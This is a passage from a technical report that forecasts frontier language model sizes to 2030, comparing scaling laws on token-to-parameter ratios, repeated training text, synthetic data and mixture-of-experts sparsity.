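| 10²⁷ | 2026 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 82 trillion |
| 10²⁸ | 2027–2028 | 9.1 trillion | 183 trillion | 6.5 trillion | 258 trillion |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 2030 | 41 trillion | 820 trillion | 29 trillion | 1,150 trillion |

Because model size grows as the square root of compute, quadrupling compute each year doubles model size each year. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal model has about 5 trillion parameters in 2027, 10 trillion in 2028, 20 trillion in 2029 and 41 trillion in 2030. The training text it needs also doubles each year, and by 2030 it exceeds the roughly 500 trillion tokens that Epoch AI estimates for the indexed web.

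These counts cover only active parameters, so a sparse model trained with the same compute would have several times as many in total. Actual runs do not follow the trend closely. Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was ahead of it in 2025, while most of the Claude models released in 2026 were far behind, if McCandlish's figures are right.

Because model size grows with the square root of compute, the size forecast is less uncertain than the compute forecast. Epoch AI's power-limited range for a run spread over many sites is 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a factor of 100, but the matching model sizes run from 13 to 129 trillion parameters, a factor of ten. Using some of the compute for reinforcement learning likewise reduces model size by a smaller proportion than it reduces pretraining compute. A developer who used half of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP for it would have 10²⁹ left for pretraining, enough for 29 trillion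 parameters.

### How much the ratio matters

At a fixed compute budget, doubling the ratio of tokens to parameters from 20 to 40 divides the number of parameters by √2, a cut of 29%, and multiplies the number of tokens by √2. Meta's researchers arrived at a ratio of about 40 when they planned Llama 3. They trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP and found the best size at each budget. Extrapolating to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter.

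In Meta's fit, the optimal number of training tokens grows as C^0.53, where C is training compute. This is slightly faster than the square root, so the number of tokens per parameter rises by about 15% with every tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolating the fit to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP gives an optimal model with 22 trillion parameters trained on about 1,500 trillion tokens, or about 69 tokens per parameter.

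*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a lower best ratio than Chinchilla's, about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, for several methods of selecting training text, with no significant trend as compute grows. The constants that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated from DeepMind's data give about 20 at Chinchilla's scale, but the ratio falls to about 13 at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP because the exponents for parameters and tokens differ slightly. The best model at that compute would have 50 trillion parameters.

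The fitting method also matters more at this scale. Estimates from DeepMind's original methods differ more than fourfold on the compute for a trillion-parameter model and almost fivefold at 10 trillion parameters, where Hoffmann and colleagues projected either 1.75 × 10²⁸ or 8.55 × 10²⁸ FLOP, depending on the method.

### Whether the best ratio rises with compute

The rule assumes that the ratio stays the same at every scale. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, argue that it rises. Their team, mostly at the Chinese company StepFun, trained about 1,000 models using roughly 3 million hours of H100 time and fitted a new loss law, which they call Farseer:

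L = U(N) + B(N)/D^A(N)

In DeepMind's law, extra text reduces the data penalty at the same rate for every model, but here the rate, A, depends on model size. With the fitted constants, A falls from about 0.42 for a model with 200 million parameters to 0.21 for one with 6.4 billion. The resulting curve gives about 20 tokens per parameter only for budgets of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP, and steadily more for larger budgets.

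If Farseer is right, the 2030 baseline has too many parameters (41 trillion) and too few tokens (820 trillion). Li and colleagues point out that the developers of Llama and Qwen have used more tokens per parameter as their budgets grew. This is weak support, because developers also over-train to make their models cheaper to serve, which would raise the number of tokens per parameter even if the compute-optimal ratio stayed constant.

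Farseer can't show how far below 41 trillion parameters the best size would be. The largest runs used to fit it took about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is more than 50 million times that. Li and colleagues tested the law on a model of 25 billion parameters, about four times the largest in the fit, and it predicted the error to within 0.47%. But the formula sets no lower limit on the size term U(N), which is 0.35 bits per character at 6.4 billion parameters and would fall to 0.014 at 40 trillion. That is far too low for real text, part of which no model can predict.

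A stronger objection comes from new analyses of the same runs. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, kept DeepMind's two penalties but raised their sum to a power k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

If k = 1, this is the old law. If k is below 1, enlarging the model helps more when there is more text. Fits to Farseer's data gave a k of about 0.4. Raising the sum to a power does not change where its minimum is, so the formula for the best split is the same as before, with different constants. On Farseer's data, the best ratio fell by about 22% with each tenfold increase in compute. Two methods that estimate the slope of the loss without assuming a law gave a slightly faster decline.

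Extended to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, these fits give 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, compared with about 380 for DeepMind's form of the law fitted to the same runs. On Meta's training runs, however, the constants imply a ratio that rises by about 18% with each tenfold increase. Videau and colleagues conclude that whether the ratio rises or falls depends on the data and the architecture, and that the choice of training settings can also affect it. *Neural Scaling Universality* gives a third reading of the Farseer runs, in which the best model size grows as the square root of compute, so the ratio stays constant.

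The next table shows what each view implies for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. All the figures extrapolate a fit by a factor of millions.

| Assumption | Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling trend from Videau and colleagues continues | 5 to 15 | 47 to 82 trillion | 410 to 710 trillion |
| Constant ratio from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* | 10 to 12 | 53 to 58 trillion | 580 to 630 trillion |
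| Re-estimated constants from Besiroglu and colleagues | 13 | 50 trillion | 670 trillion |
| Chinchilla ratio | 20 | 41 trillion | 820 trillion |
| Llama 3 ratio, held constant | 40 | 29 trillion | 1,150 trillion |
| Llama 3 ratio, rising trend continues | 69 | 22 trillion | 1,500 trillion |

A constant ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a reasonable central assumption as long as studies disagree about whether the ratio rises or falls. They can disagree this much because the loss changes very little near the best split between parameters and tokens. Meta's researchers saw the curves of loss against model size flatten around their minimums as compute grew, and concluded that small changes in the split would hardly affect the flagship model.

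With the re-estimated DeepMind constants, we can estimate how much a suboptimal ratio of tokens to parameters raises the loss. Suppose 13 tokens per parameter is optimal at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and a developer uses 40. The model is 42% smaller than the optimal one, but its loss above the floor is about 2% higher, the same increase as from wasting a tenth of the compute. A developer with another reason to prefer a smaller model can therefore train one with little increase in loss.

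## What happens to model size when unique training text runs out

The 2030 baseline of 41 trillion parameters needs 820 trillion unique training tokens, which is probably more usable text than developers can collect. A developer who runs short can train on the same text several times, put the spare compute into a larger model, or find a substitute for human writing. These choices lead to very different model sizes, so a forecast requires estimates of how much usable text exists and how much repeated text helps compared with new text.

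### How much usable text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, updated 2024) estimates the stock of public text written by people. Its central estimates are that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, with 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and that a token is about 4 bytes, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each value gives a median of 510 trillion for the indexed web, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. The median is 130 trillion for Common Crawl, the free web archive behind most open datasets, and 3,100 trillion for the whole web, including closed platforms.

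Much of this text is not worth training on. Based on experiments with filtered web text, Villalobos and colleagues thought developers could use 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. That leaves 50 to 200 trillion tokens of the indexed web. They multiplied this by three to five to allow for repeated training passes, which gave an "effective" stock of about 400 trillion tokens, some of them counted more than once. They expected a training run to need the whole effective stock in 2028, or a year earlier if developers over-train fivefold.

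Epoch AI estimates that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion token-equivalents will be available by 2030, including images and video. It assumes there are about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online, which add about 400 trillion tokens at 22 tokens per image or second. The top of the range uses generous values throughout. It assumes 2 quadrillion tokens of text, 4 quadrillion of images and video, a doubling of the total by 2030, filtering that removes 80%, and ten training passes. Without the ten passes, it would be only about 2.4 quadrillion. It's also unclear how much a model learns about language from video, and Epoch AI found little research on this.

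Nesov's figure is lower. The data shortfalls in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, 4.5-fold in 2028 and 15-fold in 2031, imply a stock of about 200 trillion unique tokens. That is at the top of the 50 to 200 trillion range for filtered text and excludes repeated passes. Developers have disclosed much smaller datasets. *Slowdown After 2028* lists 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion.

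The table shows when the unconstrained rule would use up each stock. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run on D tokens takes 6D²/20 FLOP.

| Stock | Tokens | Training compute that needs all of it (FLOP) | Year on trend | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, unfiltered | 130 trillion | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2027 | 6.5 trillion |
| Nesov's implied stock | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 2028 | 10 trillion |
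| Villalobos and colleagues' effective stock, and the low end of Epoch AI's range | 400 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁸ | 2029 | 20 trillion |
| Indexed web, unfiltered | 510 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁸ | 2029 | 26 trillion |
| Whole web, unfiltered | 3,100 trillion | 2.9 × 10³⁰ | after 2030 | 155 trillion |
| High end of Epoch AI's range | 20,000 trillion | 1.2 × 10³² | after 2030 | 1,000 trillion |

Sparse models reach the limit sooner because they train on more tokens per active parameter. At the 240 tokens per parameter that Nesov assumes for very sparse models, a run of only 10²⁷ FLOP would need 200 trillion tokens.

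### The trade between passes and parameters

If a developer has U unique tokens and trains on them for R passes, the number of training tokens is R · U. The cost formula becomes C = 6 · N · R · U, so

N = C/(6 · U · R)

When compute and the amount of unique text are both fixed, making fewer passes over the text leaves enough compute for a larger model. The next table applies the formula to a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 200 trillion unique tokens.

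| Passes | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.2 |
| 2 | 83 trillion | 400 trillion | 4.8 |
| 4 | 42 trillion | 800 trillion | 19 |
| 8 | 21 trillion | 1,600 trillion | 77 |

Four passes over 200 trillion tokens of unique text provide almost exactly as many training tokens as the unconstrained baseline. If those passes are nearly as good as four times as much unique text, the limit hardly changes the best model size in 2030. If repetition seriously hurts training, the best model could be up to four times larger. Nesov splits the shortfall evenly, increasing both the number of passes and the model size by its square root, which gives about two passes and 83 trillion parameters.

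### Repeated text that loses value

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some of them for as many as 1,500 passes. They kept the Chinchilla loss law but replaced the number of training tokens with a smaller number of effective tokens:

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))

R*, a fitted constant of about 15, sets how quickly repeats lose value. By this formula, four passes are worth about 3.7 passes of new text, 16 passes are worth about 10.5, and no number of passes is worth more than about 16. The measured losses match the formula for small numbers of passes. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens.

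Muennighoff and colleagues also discounted parameters beyond the best size for a single pass over the text, and in their fit these lost value faster than repeated tokens did. They therefore advised training smaller models for more passes. In a test with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla rule recommends reached a lower loss than one of the recommended size.

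Under this law, extra passes over the training text can stop helping but never make a model worse. Real models overfit, memorising the training text and getting worse at predicting new text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in their own runs, and their law badly underestimated the loss of a model trained for 44 passes.

### Repeated text that does harm

Lovelace and colleagues measured the harm directly. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. They fitted the ordinary loss law to the single-pass runs and used it to predict the other runs as if every token were new. The real loss was higher than predicted, and the gap grew faster than the number of passes. Their full law adds a penalty for it:

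L = E + A/N^α + B/(U · R)^β + P · (R − 1)^δ · (N/U^γ)^κ

With the fitted exponents, doubling the number of extra passes roughly triples the penalty, and doubling the model size multiplies it by about 2.5. Doubling the unique text cuts the penalty by 45%. The full law explained 99% of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58% for the 2023 law.

Lovelace and colleagues then trained the model that each law predicted would be best for the same text and compute. The results below are from the largest test of the three laws, which used 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower is better.

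| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, with repeats counted as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Extra compute can even make the model worse. With half the compute and the same text, the Chinchilla law gave a 390-million-parameter model trained for eight passes over the text, which reached a perplexity of 18.95. Doubling the compute raised the perplexity to 20.44.

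This test had much less unique text per parameter than frontier training is likely to have. The 2.2-billion-parameter model had about 0.2 unique tokens per parameter, whereas the 2030 baseline would have about five even with a stock of only 200 trillion tokens.

The best size also depends heavily on weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at each update, which discourages memorisation. Increasing it tenfold cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. With 500 million tokens and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the law gave 5 billion parameters and two passes over the data at the standard setting, but 2.5 billion and four passes at the strong one. The smaller model did better, with a perplexity of 16.63 against 18.16.

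### Why the advice conflicts

Lovelace and colleagues recommended larger models and fewer passes than Muennighoff and colleagues did in 2023. In an appendix, Lovelace and colleagues trace the conflict to the 2023 study's use of constants from DeepMind's experiments in the ordinary loss law. Muennighoff and colleagues had not fitted those constants to their own runs, which used a different tokeniser and training code. The borrowed constants explained only 71% of the variation among the 2023 study's single-pass runs, where repetition plays no part. Refitting them raised the figure to 99%.

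The discount on excess parameters had been compensating for poorly fitted constants. After the refit, the constant that controls it rose from 5.3 to about 3,300, which effectively removes the discount. The recommendation for 25 billion unique tokens then reversed, favoring larger models and fewer passes over the data.

The smaller model did better in the 2023 test. At 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, 20 tokens per parameter gives a model of about 8.8 billion parameters, and one 27% smaller has about 6.4 billion. The constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the 2023 runs put the best size at about 5.5 billion, even if all the text were new. The larger model was therefore probably too big for that dataset from the start, so the result is weak evidence that repetition favours smaller models.

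Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found another reason for conflicting advice: studies hold different things fixed. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes and found that the harm from repetition followed a single quantity:

z = (R − 1) · N/U

When every model gets the same text, a larger model has a larger z and should make fewer passes over it. In a separate set of runs on a billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. When the text grows in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changes, and on web text it stayed near four.

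Chai and Xiong also found that, as compute grows, a developer with a fixed stock of text should at first increase model size and passes together, each roughly as the square root of compute. For 500 million unique tokens, the predicted loss was lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. Within the range they studied, using more compute than this raised the predicted loss, however it was divided between size and passes. They think further gains would need much larger models with fewer passes, as Lovelace and colleagues advise. The two recommendations therefore apply at different degrees of scarcity, and a run with about 20 training tokens per parameter is still in the range where both size and passes should grow.

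Repeating code and other highly predictable text did more harm than repeating prose. When Chai and Xiong repeated each chunk of text many times in a row instead of returning to it once per pass, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, far more than it did with a few well-spaced passes.

### When a developer can buy more text

The laws above treat the stock of text as fixed, but a developer can sometimes license or commission more. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, put a price on each unique token and asked how to divide a budget between text and compute. Their law also has an overfitting penalty, but the penalty depends only on model size and the amount of unique text, not on the number of passes. Their law had the lowest typical error of the six they compared in 16 of 18 extrapolation tests.

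The next table gives their worked example for a fixed budget. The price ratio is the cost of one unique token divided by the cost of one FLOP.

| Price ratio | Parameters | Unique tokens | Passes | Share of budget spent on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (free text) | 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 1 | 0% |
| 10¹⁰ (web text) | 4.4 billion | 120 billion | 2.7 | 12% |
| 10¹² (licensed text) | 1.2 billion | 6.3 billion | 80 | 63% |
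| 10¹³ (expert writing or simulation) | 210 million | 860 million | 1,250 | 86% |

Expensive text therefore leads to smaller models, partly because the developer has less money left for compute. Bryant and Liu chose illustrative overfitting constants that would make the penalty matter, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size. A frontier developer working mostly with web text would be near the top of the table, where the model is only 15% smaller than with free text.

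### Tuned weight decay, ensembles and the quadrillion-parameter claim

In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) noticed that, under the Lovelace law, the lowest possible loss on a small, fixed dataset oddly falls with compute at first and then rises. They attributed part of this to using the same weight decay at every scale, which left models trained for many passes with far too little.

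Researchers tuned weight decay and learning rate for 110 combinations of text quantity, model size and number of passes over the text, using 25 to 400 million unique tokens and models of 30 to 398 million parameters. The best weight decay rose with both model size and the number of passes. They also used ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained models. An ensemble uses more compute without making any one model more prone to memorise the text.

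On 100 million unique tokens, the older recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and more compute raised it. The new recipe reached 3.27 at the same budget and fell below 3.20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Tuning without ensembles only delayed the rise in loss. In the best allocations, model size and passes over the data grew quickly at first and then levelled off, and further compute went into more ensemble members.

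Ensembles would be worthwhile for frontier training only with very large compute budgets. By Baron and colleagues' rule of thumb, a second ensemble member becomes worthwhile at about 1.4 × 10⁴ · U^1.9 FLOP, where U is the number of unique training tokens. With 200 trillion unique tokens, that is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, a hundred times the projected run for 2030.

A month later, members of the same team at the company Q Labs made a much bolder claim. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, extrapolated the law to 5 trillion unique tokens and 10²⁹ FLOP. They concluded that the best parameter count would be roughly 1.7 quadrillion, about 7,000 times what Chinchilla gives. Part of their motivation is a comparison with people, who learn from about 200 million tokens and have, by their count, 100 trillion synapses.

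The comparison with Chinchilla exaggerates the difference in model size. The Chinchilla figure of 250 billion parameters is the best size for one pass over 5 trillion tokens, a run that would take only 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a 13,000th of the scenario's 10²⁹ FLOP. With unlimited text, the Chinchilla rule would give a model of about 29 trillion parameters for 10²⁹ FLOP, so the real gap is about 60-fold.

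The total also counts every model in the ensemble. By Baron and colleagues' rule of thumb, that budget would train three or four separate models, so none would have more than about 600 trillion parameters. Each is probably smaller still, because the total probably includes snapshots, which are copies of the same model that the method saves at different points in one training run. A budget of 10²⁹ FLOP is only enough to train 1.7 quadrillion parameters for two passes over 5 trillion tokens, but Vegesna and colleagues write that the models train for several.

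The extrapolation also goes far beyond the experiments. Five trillion tokens is 12,500 times the largest dataset in the fit, and 10²⁹ FLOP is a billion times the largest budget at which the team tested its recipe. Developers have more text than the scenario assumes, since DeepSeek used more than six times as much for V4-Pro.

### What the laws give for a frontier run

The table shows how much each overfitting law would add to the loss of the 2030 baseline, a model with 41 trillion parameters trained for 4.1 passes over 200 trillion tokens. For comparison, under the re-estimated DeepMind constants, that model's loss would be about 0.016 above the floor if all its text were new.

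| Law | Added loss from repetition |
|---|---|
| Lovelace and colleagues, standard weight decay | 2.6 |
| Chai and Xiong | about 0.03 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay | 0.0004 |

The top figure is not credible, since it is larger than the loss floor. Under the same law, stronger weight decay makes the penalty 6,000 times smaller, mostly because it raises the exponent γ. At standard weight decay γ is 0.64, so the penalty triples when the model and the text both grow tenfold. At strong weight decay γ is 1.04, so the penalty shrinks slightly. Extrapolating from a billion parameters to 41 trillion turns small errors in γ into very large errors in the penalty.

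Even so, the figures narrow the range of plausible model sizes. If the penalty is as small as the strong weight decay fit implies, the best choice is still the baseline of about 41 trillion parameters and four passes. If it is as large as Chai and Xiong's law implies, it outweighs the gain from extra passes, and the best choice is one pass with about 167 trillion parameters. By the DeepMind constants, the larger model's loss above the floor would be only about 10% higher than with unlimited text.

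A shortage of text therefore seems more likely to raise the best size of a frontier model than to lower it, though by no more than about fourfold in 2030. The 2023 advice to train smaller models is based on a poor fit, and expensive text has little effect on the best size as long as most training text comes from the web. With tuned weight decay, the increase is probably near the low end of the range. If the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute, as Li and colleagues argue, the text would run out sooner.

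### Synthetic text

Developers could also use models to write training text. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how much compute this would take if an existing model wrote the text for a new model with ten times its training compute. If the existing model reasons step by step, using ten times the usual compute per answer, its writing might be as good as that of a model trained with ten times the compute. Generating the dataset would then take about as much compute as training the new model on it.

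On that estimate, generating synthetic text would use half of a budget of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This would cut the 2030 model to about 29 trillion parameters, as would spending half the budget on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI calls the calculation very speculative, and when it published the estimate, nobody had successfully used synthetic text at scale for frontier pretraining.

Models can generate text in large amounts, so quantity is not the main obstacle to training on it. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Paying people to write would be far more expensive, since 10 million people typing full-time would produce about 70 trillion words a year at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. But when models are trained repeatedly on model output, their text can become less varied and less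 realistic than human writing. Mixing in human text reduces the problem.

Splitting the same words into different tokens on each pass is a way to vary repeated text with less compute. When Chai and Xiong tested this method in 2026, it raised the loss slightly at up to four passes, but at 16 passes it lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte, removing most of the harm from heavy repetition. The team behind the model ERNIE 5.0 uses the method in large-scale pretraining. It would do little for a frontier run that needs only about four passes.

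Synthetic text works best where a program can check it, as in code and mathematics. A developer can generate many solutions, run the tests and keep the ones that pass. This is especially useful for code, which suffered most from repetition in Chai and Xiong's experiments. Models trained on code did best with about three passes over the data, and twelve passes produced worse models than one.

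## Sparse mixture-of-experts models and their effect on parameter counts

The compute rule gives only the number of active parameters, which is 41 trillion in the 2030 baseline. A mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count depends on sparsity too. Sparsity also changes the best ratio of tokens to active parameters, so it affects both the active and total counts.

### How a model routes a token to its experts

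A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the token's representation, a list of several thousand numbers. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, write the output as

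y = Σ gᵢ(h) · Eᵢ(h), summed over the k experts with the highest scores

Here h is the token's representation, Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(h) is the weight the router gives it.

*GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes the steps in Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 896 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer:

1. The router multiplies the token's 7,168 numbers by a matrix to get 896 scores, one per expert, and squeezes each score to between 0 and 1.
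2. It adds a correction to each score and picks the 16 experts with the highest results.
3. It rescales the original scores of those 16, without the corrections, and uses them as weights.
4. The layer compresses the token to 3,584 numbers, runs the 16 experts on it, and adds up their weighted outputs.
5. The layer expands the result to its original width and adds the output of two shared experts, which process every token.

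Without the corrections to balance the load, a router can send most tokens to a few experts. The other experts then learn little, and their chips sit idle while the overloaded ones finish. In a common method, after each training step, the software counts the tokens each expert received, then raises the corrections of underused experts and lowers those of overused ones. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) describe this method in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* and built their own on it. Moonshot replaced these repeated adjustments with a method that sets the allocation directly from the distribution of the router's scores.

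Picking the right experts matters much more than weighting them precisely. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports a test on Google's Gemma 4 26B, which uses 8 of 128 experts. Weighting the chosen eight equally raised perplexity by 34%, while choosing eight at random raised it 25-fold.

### Why compute follows active parameters and memory follows total

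Kimi K3's published dimensions imply that its experts hold about 2.72 trillion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. Each of the 92 layers has 896 experts, and each expert has three 3,584 by 3,072 matrices, or about 33 million parameters. A token passes through only 16 experts per layer, which hold about 49 billion parameters across all layers. The other 55 billion of K3's 104 billion active parameters are in attention, the shared experts and other parts that every token uses.

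The compute formula counts only active parameters because experts that the router skips do no arithmetic. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared this formula with a detailed count of operations and found the two close at every sparsity tested. But the chips must keep all 2.8 trillion parameters in memory, because the next token may need different experts.

Many papers define sparsity as the inactive share, S, instead of the ratio of total to active parameters, s. The two convert by

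s = 1/(1 − S) and S = 1 − 1/s

At 8x sparsity, 87.5% of a model's parameters are inactive for any token, and at 30x, 96.7% are. Abnar and colleagues instead measure sparsity by the share of experts that are inactive, which overstates the ratio of total to active parameters because attention parameters are always active. In K3, 98.2% of the experts are inactive for any token, which would suggest 56x sparsity, but by parameters K3 is only 27x sparse. In Abnar and colleagues' models, having 98% of experts inactive corresponds to roughly 38x sparsity by parameters if one expert is active, and 8x corresponds to having about 90% of experts inactive.

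### Total and active counts of released models

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18x |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 31x |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2026 | 26 billion | 4 billion | 6.5x |
| K2-Horizon | 2026 | 375 billion | 23 billion | 16x |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 20x |
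| A.X K2 | 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 21x |
| Qwen 3.8 | 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 25x |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27x |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33x |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 552 billion | 8 or 16 billion | 69x or 35x |

DeepSeek-V3 is the base model of DeepSeek R1 and has the same parameter counts. From V3 to Kimi K3, total parameters grew 4.2-fold and active parameters 2.8-fold, so most of the growth in size came with growth in active parameters. Sparsity has no clear trend among the large models. *Kimi K3* describes K3 as a step up in sparsity, but by parameter counts it is slightly less sparse than K2.

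Developers often choose total and active parameter counts separately. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the South Korean government's programme to build a national AI model. The model's developers derived a target for total parameters from the compute they had, then reached it by raising the number of experts per layer from 192 to 256 while keeping the active count at 33 billion.

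### How the best sparsity changes with compute

Abnar and colleagues trained models at five compute budgets, from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP, with 0% to 98% of the experts inactive. At each budget, they fitted a surface relating loss to total model size and sparsity.

When total size was not limited, sparser models always did better. As sparsity rose, the best total size went up and the best active size went down, which left compute for more training tokens. Extra stored parameters shrink the size penalty while adding almost no compute, so the developer gains more by using compute to train on more text, which shrinks the data penalty.

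When total size was fixed, loss was lowest at an intermediate sparsity. The best sparsity was higher for larger models and generally fell as compute grew, although one line in the paper's discussion gives the opposite trend for compute. Dense models were best at most compute budgets when total parameters were below about 500 million.

Abnar and colleagues then fitted a law with sparsity built in:

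L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ · N^γ) + e

N is the total number of parameters. The fitted λ is negative, so the third term shrinks as the model becomes sparser. The fitted δ and γ are almost equal, so the fourth term effectively penalizes having few active parameters.

Nesov uses this study to set the ratios in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*. He reads its plots as showing that a model with 8x sparsity matches a dense model trained with three times the compute, and that one with 30x sparsity matches a dense model trained with six times the compute. He also assumes that the best number of tokens per active parameter rises by the same factors, from 40 for a dense model to 120 and 240. Abnar and colleagues do not state these multipliers in words, but their fitted law can be used to check them. For the best models at 10²¹ FLOP, the law gives larger compute gains than Nesov's,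 about 5x at 8x sparsity and more than 10x at 30x. Tokens per active parameter rise much less than he assumes, by about 1.8x and 2.1x.

Two other laws can settle part of the disagreement. Sarkar and colleagues, at Amazon, fitted a similar law to models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total. Their law has an extra variable for how finely the developer divides the experts. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, trained more than 280 models with up to 5 billion total parameters, using one active expert per layer. They fitted

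L = a · Ê^δ · N^(α + γ ln Ê) + b · Ê^ω · D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

where N is the number of active parameters and Ê is an adjusted count of experts. For any fixed number of experts this is the Chinchilla law, with constants that depend on that number. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) adds the share of experts that are always active, and reports that models with such shared experts clearly beat models without them.

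The table compares the estimates at 10²¹ FLOP. The row for Sarkar and colleagues assumes experts a quarter the width of an ordinary feed-forward network.

| Estimate | Gain in compute, 8x | Gain in compute, 30x | Rise in tokens per active parameter, 8x | Rise in tokens per active parameter, 30x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov, from the plots | 3x | 6x | 3x | 6x |
| Law from Abnar and colleagues | about 5x | more than 10x | 1.8x | 2.1x |
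| Law from Sarkar and colleagues | about 4x | about 7x | 3.6x | 7.5x |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues, 8 and 32 experts | not given | not given | 2.3x | 4.0x |

The Amazon law supports Nesov's reading, including the claim that the two factors rise together. The results of Ludziejewski and colleagues fall in between, because their models with 8 and 32 experts have only about 6x and 22x sparsity. Nesov's figures are therefore reasonable for runs of about 10²¹ FLOP.

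It is doubtful that such large increases in tokens per active parameter hold for frontier runs. In the configurations listed by Ludziejewski and colleagues, the increase shrinks as compute grows. With 32 experts, it is 6.5-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, 4.0-fold at 10²¹ and 2.4-fold at 10²². The scaling law from Abnar and colleagues follows the same trend. For a given amount of compute, a smaller increase means a larger model trained on fewer tokens. At the 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP that Nesov assumes for Claude Mythos 5, a ratio of 72 tokens per active parameter instead of 120 gives 1.7 trillion active parameters instead of 1.3 trillion.

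The laws disagree even more about the gain in compute. Ludziejewski and colleagues found that the compute savings from experts grow with the training budget. Davidson suggests the same possibility in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), though with numbers invented for illustration. In the law from Abnar and colleagues, sparse models have a lower loss floor than dense ones, so sparsity always helps. In the Amazon law, λ has the opposite sign and the floor rises with sparsity. This makes little difference at 10²¹ FLOP, but when the law is extrapolated, the best sparsity is about 20x at 10²⁶ FLOP and below 2x at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Neither law is very reliable when extrapolated to larger runs. Sarkar and colleagues list λ among the constants that their data do not determine individually, and the lower floor in the Abnar law is hard to explain, since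 the unpredictable part of a text should not depend on the model.

### What sparsity does to the 2030 baseline

The next table applies these results to a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, assuming unlimited text and a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter for dense models. The ranges use the smallest and largest increases in tokens per active parameter from the three fitted laws at 10²¹ FLOP.

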